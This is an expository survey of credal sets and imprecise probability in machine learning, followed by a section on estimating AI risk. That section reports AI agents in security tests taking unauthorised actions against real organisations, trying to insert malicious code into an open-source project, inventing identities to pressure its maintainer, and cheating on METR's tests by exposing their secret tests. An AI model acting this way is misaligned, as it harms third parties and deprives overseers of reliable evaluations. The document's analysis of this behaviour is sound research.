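A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, so researchers cannot list every setting that fits the training data and instead approximate the set of plausible networks. One method, the credal wrapper, trains several networks from different random starting weights and takes the lowest and highest probability they give each class. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes credal ensembling, which first discards the networks whose predictions lie farthest from a representative prediction.

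Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that disagreement between such networks mainly reflects chance in the training process rather than what the data leave uncertain. Even this disagreement may shrink with large models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports Kirsch's finding that an ensemble of large models can behave like far fewer models because its members implicitly share weights. Wang and colleagues deliberately make the networks differ by training each on a different share of every batch, from all the examples down to only the half on which that network does worst. They do this because future data may look more like the difficult examples.

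In credal deep ensembles, each network is trained to predict probability intervals directly, with a lower and an upper probability for each class. The upper probability is trained on all the examples and the lower one mainly on the difficult ones. Michele Caprio and colleagues instead use Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over the weights and update it on the data. They start with a set of these distributions rather than a single one.

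Random-set networks output a belief function. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) proposed a design that scores sets of classes as well as single classes. If the masses are 0.5 on {cat}, 0.3 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on {cat, dog, fox}, the probability of a cat is between 0.5 and 1, and its pignistic probability is about 0.72. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) calculates such bounds for photographs, and *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models. Ten classes give 1,023 non-empty sets to score, and each further class roughly doubles the number.

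### Keeping the networks that fit well enough

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's plausibility by how well it fits the training data. A network's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to all the training labels, divided by the probability that the best-fitting network gives them. The method keeps networks whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α, which resembles the learning rule that drops probability functions that predicted the evidence badly. For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the method keeps probabilities from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes a fair coin, whose relative likelihood is 0.82. With α = 0.8, it keeps the fair coin.

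One approach for neural networks first trains a single network as well as possible. It then trains several others, each of which starts out nearly certain of a particular class, and stops each one when its relative likelihood reaches a target between α and 1. Without these extreme starting points, the networks tend to end up with similar predictions.

They tested the method on pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled for whether one followed from the other, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and on MRI scans that radiologists had rated for quality, treating the proportions of human answers as the true probabilities. They compared it with the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, Caprio's sets of priors and credal deep ensembles, measuring how often each method's credal set contained the true distribution and how narrow its intervals were. Lowering α let the new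 method cover the true distribution far more often than credal ensembling could, but widened its intervals. The credal wrapper did about as well at the one width it offers. Credal deep ensembles gave very narrow intervals and often missed the true distribution, because their training pushes the lower probability towards the upper one.

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether the sets widen for unfamiliar pictures. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar pictures showed house numbers, the credal wrapper scored 0.957 and the sets of priors 0.907. The new method scored 0.948 with α = 1, which requires every network to fit about as well as the best one, but 0.906 with α = 0.8 and 0.582 with α = 0.2. The low values of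 α that make the sets most likely to contain the true distribution therefore make them worst at picking out unfamiliar pictures.

### Evidential deep learning

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a distribution over distributions, usually a Dirichlet distribution. For two classes this is a beta distribution, like one over the bias of a coin. A flat distribution such as Beta(1,1) is supposed to indicate ignorance, and a concentrated one such as Beta(50,50) is supposed to indicate knowledge.

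Wang and colleagues cite several recent criticisms of the method. In 2024, Juergens and colleagues examined how much a network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on new data from the same source, and found that the bounds from evidential deep learning differed substantially from this variation. A reason to expect this is that most training pictures have only one label, which gives little information about how concentrated the distribution should be. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50), for example, give a single head the same probability, 1/2. The result therefore depends heavily on the training formula that the designer chose.

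### Separating ignorance from noise

Users of a credal set often want a number for each kind of uncertainty. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For two classes, entropy is 0 if one class is certain and 1 if both are equally probable. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that this difference has no clear meaning. For example, the probability intervals from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.45 to 0.55 are equally wide, but the entropy difference is 0.090 for the first and 0.007 for the second.

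The volume of the set is another candidate, but González-García and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Yusuf Sale and colleagues, say it is of limited use with more than two classes. In an extreme case, if ten networks each give a distribution over 100 classes, the smallest convex set containing the ten distributions has zero volume however much the networks disagree, just as a flat sheet has no volume.

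González-García and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty with distances between distributions instead. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two distributions in the credal set. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class. The aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution is 1 minus the probability of its most likely class, so a credal set generally has a range of aleatoric uncertainties.

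| Probability of cat rather than dog | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |

With this distance, the epistemic measure is half of a measure that Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) had derived from upper and lower probabilities in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*.

To test the measures, González-García and colleagues let classifiers decline the most uncertain cases and calculated accuracy on the rest, averaged over different rejection rates. On 59 datasets with up to ten classes, accuracy was 86.8% with the distance measure of epistemic uncertainty and 79.5% with the entropy difference. An older measure that sums over every set of classes reached 87.1%, but took about nine seconds per dataset instead of 0.004. On the five datasets with more than ten classes, accuracy was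 89.8% with the distance measure and 84.5% with the entropy difference. A weakness of the distance measure is that a single badly trained network can enlarge the greatest distance in the set.

No formula determines what should count as ignorance. Suppose seven of ten people label a picture "cat". *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) represents this label by all the distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. It trains one output on the worst case for the remaining 0.3 and another on the best case, and treats the gap between the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues train an output to predict how much people disagree, and treat the predicted disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. The ten labels alone do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The disagreement looks like ambiguity in the picture if a thousand more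 people would divide in the same way, but it is a gap in the evidence if the three dissenters were careless.

### Guarding against the worst losses

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use credal sets to avoid very large losses. They aim to minimise the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%. This objective alone changes which probabilities a classifier should predict. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and only losses above a threshold count. The best prediction is then 0.61 and 0.39, which slightly increases the loss in the likely case to reduce the loss in the unlikely one.

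But this correction requires the true probabilities, and estimates of them are least reliable for rare outcomes. The researchers therefore build a credal set for each new input from the training examples that the network represents similarly, weighted by similarity. If 60% of the weight is on "cat", α is 0.95 and the total weight is 10, the probability of a cat runs from 0.55 to 0.65. If the total weight is only 0.2, it runs from 0.26 to 0.88. The program then applies Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, to the losses above the threshold.

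They first repeated the test with unfamiliar pictures, again with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the scores against photographs of other kinds of objects and against house numbers.

| Source of the credal set | Other objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| similar training examples (the new method) | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| networks trained on difficult examples | 0.918 | 0.972 |
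| relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.969 |
| sets of priors | 0.867 | 0.892 |

Wang and colleagues had reported that training on difficult examples consistently beat other credal methods, but here it only tied with the credal wrapper. Löhr and colleagues also repeat a criticism of all such tests, that uncertainty about a picture's label differs from uncertainty about whether the picture comes from a new source.

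To test decisions, researchers trained a network on tissue images and then showed it increasingly distorted versions. Their method had the lowest average of the worst losses, or tied for it, at every level of distortion. Its overall average loss was slightly higher than that of the other methods when the distortion was mild and lower when it was severe.

They also simulated a car on a small map. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and is better on average than a long detour, but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The planning program learns from a fixed record in which each hazardous square appears only a few times. If the squares are equally dangerous, the car crashes on about 10% of crossings, so a record with five observations of each square has a one-in-five chance of containing no crash. In that case, a program that minimised the worst losses according to the observed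 frequencies took the short route. The program with credal sets never crashed, because the sets still allowed for crashes that were not in the record. When the record was long enough to reveal the danger, both programs took the detour. Neither aimed to maximise the average result, which favours the short route.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, comes from research on AI safety. It addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian reinforcement learning assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. This can't hold for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis may therefore be a set of environments, and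 the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

The theory also changes how the agent learns. Each member of the set consists of a weighted probability distribution and a number called an offset. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent records in the offset the value its plan would have had in them. Lena's bet on the painted coin gains 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Under Γ-maximin, she refuses it after seeing either "X" or "not X", although it was worth 1 beforehand. Now suppose she uses offsets, plans to take the bet whichever words she sees, and sees "X". If x is the probability of X, taking the bet contributes (4x − 1)/2 from the words she sees and (3 − 4x)/2 from the words she doesn't, which total 1 for every x. If she refuses, only (3 − 4x)/2 is left, which is −0.3 when x is 0.9. She therefore takes the bet and has no reason to avoid looking at the coin.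 The drawback is that her choice depends on results she knows did not happen.

Ahamed, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. Their environments are very small, and most are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with different probabilities. When the agent had only one probability distribution, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

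In one experiment, the payout probability could change in every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It outperformed Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed values would also pull the second lever.

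They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can also take an open box containing $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, the closed box alone is worth $10α on average and both boxes are worth $(11 − 10α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice throughout, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

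In the most informative experiment, one lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the lever with the better odds occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty, while the Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability. The table gives the results for agents that always took the option that looked best. Regret is the shortfall in reward from the best possible policy.

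| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong and no better than one whose prior was right. In safe worlds the worse lever yields 0.4 less reward per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it about 99 times. A moderately cautious Bayesian might also have avoided the catastrophe, but the experiment did not include one with a prior between 1% and 99%. The regrets in the risky worlds fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, and at that rate the lever that is better in safe worlds has the lower expected value once the probability of a risky world exceeds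 4%.

The agent handles only a few hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, and none of its tasks requires planning several steps ahead. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

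## Whether some questions about AI have no precise probability

Researchers can run a small simulated agent thousands of times and count its crashes. They also have counts for some questions about the most advanced AI systems. For others they have only a trend, whose value depends on how they measure it. They have neither counts nor a trend for the question people argue about most, which is whether AI will cause a global catastrophe.

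### Counting what agents do

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tasked seven AI models with breaking into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. One of the 10 was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

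Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model turns such counts into intervals. With s = 2, the probability that another run would include an unauthorised action is 0.20 to 0.24 for Mythos 5 and 0.03 to 0.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These intervals apply only to further runs of the same test, and the model assumes that earlier runs do not influence later ones. This assumption is doubtful here because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

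Different tests can rank two models in opposite orders, and both results can be right. AISI later reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. But when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The rate also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. AISI defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that an agent takes to achieve its goal, and by that definition Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

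### METR's three answers

Cheating causes more trouble when it affects the measurement itself. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. The estimate depends on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

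| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

As a simpler example, suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. We know only that the share it could have solved honestly is between 0.4 and 0.7, because it might have solved any number of the three tasks it cheated on. Leaving those tasks out gives 4/7, or about 0.57, which is right only if the model would have done as well on them as on the others. METR's range is much wider, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

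But some people may want to know what a model can achieve by any means, and for them a successful exploit arguably counts as a success. So part of the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from asking different questions, and a probability distribution over the three figures would confuse that difference with uncertainty about the answer to each question. METR didn't choose a number. It cautiously concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol's software skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

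### The case against a number for catastrophe

Nobody can run a test to find the probability of an AI catastrophe, or extrapolate it from a series of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. She can point to similar events, as a car insurer does, but she can learn little about losing control of a superintelligent machine from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. She can use a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. They can do this because the process is purely physical, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and governance. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement.

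Judgements vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

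Few participants changed their minds. The spread reflects disagreement between people who each gave an exact figure, not an imprecise credence, and an official who reads the table would need a reason to adopt the whole range as her own. Lohn proposes asking each expert how much of the question she considers unknown, which would provide information the table lacks.

The official also can't easily find out which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters whose events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly overstates rare dangers. They calculate that, if the two forecast different events, the better forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of getting the better Brier score. If they forecast the same events, luck affects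 both alike and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still hundreds of times more questions than the Good Judgment Project asked.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or start forecasting about it. They find the reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low less persuasive, and set them aside by arguing that those who want to restrict AI must justify their figures. That argument is about who has to provide the evidence, and it does not lower the probability.

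### When rival theories fit the same facts

Another argument against a precise number uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose one theory gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.01, and both predict everything observed so far equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the observations do not change anyone's confidence in either theory. A person who began 80% confident in the first theory still gives a catastrophe a probability of about 0.40, and a person who began 20% confident in it gives about 0.11. Preferring the simpler theory does not help much, because which theory is simpler depends on the concepts used to state them, just as spreading probability evenly gives different results depending on how the possibilities are listed.

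The two people may also disagree about which conclusion the evidence supports. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI presents Astra's smaller number of flags as part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people want. Someone who thinks that an honest model and a deceptive one would both produce few flags learns nothing from a low count. METR thinks that settling the matter would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

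People who disagree could agree in advance on which observable events would come before a catastrophe and how each should change their estimates. They would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Extinction is clear enough, but some people include any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite period of history can show that a loss is permanent.

### The replies

The weakest premise is that the theories fit present evidence equally well. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about algorithms, companies and governments, and they can check many of those claims now. For example, the AISI incident counts against the view that agents deceive people only on instruction, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It is much harder to say how far the incident supports predictions of catastrophe, because many theories that predict no catastrophe also allow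 for agents that cheat when a task is difficult. The evidence so far can rule out some of the more extreme probabilities without singling out one value.

People can sometimes make a good estimate without precedents. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit see a body the size of the Moon heading towards them. They know enough physics to be nearly certain of the result. A critic can accept this and reply that the inhabitants agree about the mechanism, but people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI.

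Many people also reply that governments have to decide something, and that leaving AI alone is also a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, although this is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. Distrusting every theory also doesn't automatically lead to a low estimate. If a person's theory gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.9, and she thinks the theory has a 50% chance of being right, her overall estimate is 0.5 if she would otherwise have said 0.1, but 0.85 if she would otherwise have said 0.8.

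Numerical estimates can prevent some misunderstandings, but they can also mislead. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is wary of calling the risk "nonzero" because people take that to mean very small, and he estimates it at near 10% over the next hundred years. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her figure was only 15%.

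Often a decision needs only a rough probability. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and would cut the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost 10,000. The measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.001, and most of the experts in the tournament and the median superforecaster put it above that. If the measure costs 20, the threshold is 0.02. The median AI expert would then favour it, but at least three quarters of the superforecasters would not. The official does not have to justify choosing 3% over 2.9%, but for the more expensive measure she cannot avoid the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters.

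Defenders of exact numbers add that ranges waste information, and the loss grows when a question has several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five events in turn, each with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if the earlier ones have happened. Its probability is then anywhere from 0.33 to 0.59. Someone who could tell that each step had a probability of 0.82 would get 0.37, while 0.88 would give 0.53. Friedman and colleagues found that good forecasters can make fairly fine distinctions about geopolitics, but it is unknown whether anyone can make them about the steps to an AI catastrophe.

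### Cluelessness

In the example of the safety measure, the measure lowered the probability of a catastrophe by assumption. Philosophers say that people are clueless when they cannot tell whether an act's total consequences, including those in the distant future, are good or bad. Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of case. In the first, such as helping a stranger across the road, the act will change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so it seems fair to treat them as cancelling out. In the second, which is more troubling, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

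Another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, connected this with maximality. He concluded that this decision rule does not support the priorities of most effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

Research on keeping AI systems under human control could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it could also increase it by speeding up AI development or making companies complacent. Suppose that, across a donor's credal set, the effect of funding this research ranges from lowering the probability of a takeover by two in a million to raising it by one in a million. The value of preventing a takeover depends on how much better a future under human control would be. Since such a future might be a tyranny, the difference could range from −0.2 to 1 on some scale of value. If every combination is in her set, the expected value of funding the research ranges from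 −1 to 2 millionths of a unit. Maximality then permits her either to fund it or not, because neither choice is better under every probability function in her set.

Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, gives an answer, but the answer depends on what the donor counts. Suppose the expected value of the future is −100 without the research and −98 with it under a pessimistic probability function, and 100 without the research and 99 with it under an optimistic one. If she looks at the difference the research makes, the worst case is a loss of 1, so she should not fund it. If she looks at the value of the whole future, the research improves the worst case from −100 to −98, so she should fund it.

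Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, deny that the uncertainty is this great. They argue that many of our decisions today matter most for their effect on the far future. In their view, every probability function in any reasonable credal set implies that efforts to reduce AI risk save more than one life per $100,000. If they are right, such efforts do a great deal of good under all the functions, and the imprecision concerns only how much.

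The opposite case rests on unawareness. Many consequences that determine an act's total value are ones nobody has thought of, so they belong to the catch-all hypothesis. The good and bad ones may not cancel out, because the possibilities people do think of are a biased sample, shaped by their interests and the people they talk to. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of AI systems realises that her campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy. Perhaps she should now expect more unpleasant surprises, but it is unclear how many. Even the possibilities she has listed are coarse. "Humans stay in control" covers both wonderful and dreadful futures, and dividing it further soon produces more categories than she can assess. On this argument, a reasonable credal set includes probability functions on which reducing AI risk does harm.

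One reply is that people have looked hard for ways in which work on AI safety could backfire, and if most of what they find is far-fetched, that is evidence against serious ones. The scenario with the hostile AI, for instance, works only if public sympathy makes the difference for that AI. A defender of the argument can answer that the people who looked shared the same biases. Critics also complain that an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability that a project speeds up AI is suspiciously convenient, since it is centred exactly on 0.5, the value that expresses ignorance. But maximality does not need this symmetry, because with an interval from 0.45 to 0.65, the project would still be more likely to speed AI up on some probability functions and more likely to slow it down on others.

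The dispute is over which probability functions a credal set should include. If it must include every function that the evidence does not exclude, Vallinder's argument applies, and people would be clueless about what a friend will have for dinner as well as about AI. If it includes only reasonable functions, both sides rely on their sense of what is reasonable. The argument from unawareness is stronger for the total value of the far future than for narrower aims, such as helping people alive today survive the next twenty years, because fewer unlisted consequences affect these.

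### Plans that do not rest on one forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies could still be inadequate if the risk is high, so it makes sense to test them against that case too.

Some researchers have begun to apply robust decision making, which tests plans against many futures, to AI policy. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks beyond two years and risks less likely than one in 100,000 years. They note that influenza topped Britain's risk register before COVID-19, and that the preparations had not anticipated a disease that spreads without symptoms. They propose asking what a government must be able to do in many different AI crises,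 without estimating how likely each one is. For each of four threats, such as loss of control over an AI system, they build scenarios from every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. Raters then judge how useful each government capability would be in each scenario.

In their pilot, most of the decision rules they tried gave nearly the same ranking. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries came near the top almost every time. The exception, a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, put containing deployed systems first. A government might therefore be able to start work before it has settled its attitude to risk. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking means little. The method also does not avoid probabilities entirely, because it scores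 a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps, which gives each scenario the same weight. Where several scenarios fitted, the researchers chose the more severe.

Other proposals rely on agreed triggers. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified crises. He still holds that expected value calculations favor preventing an existential catastrophe, and such calculations need probabilities of some kind. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes rules that would remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Controls would tighten automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear, and there would be reviews every three or six months. He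 has not tested the framework.

With such triggers, nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive, but someone still has to decide whether it has. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing once they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay. If a government had set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have set it off under METR's estimates that excluded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes, but not under the estimate that counted them as failures.
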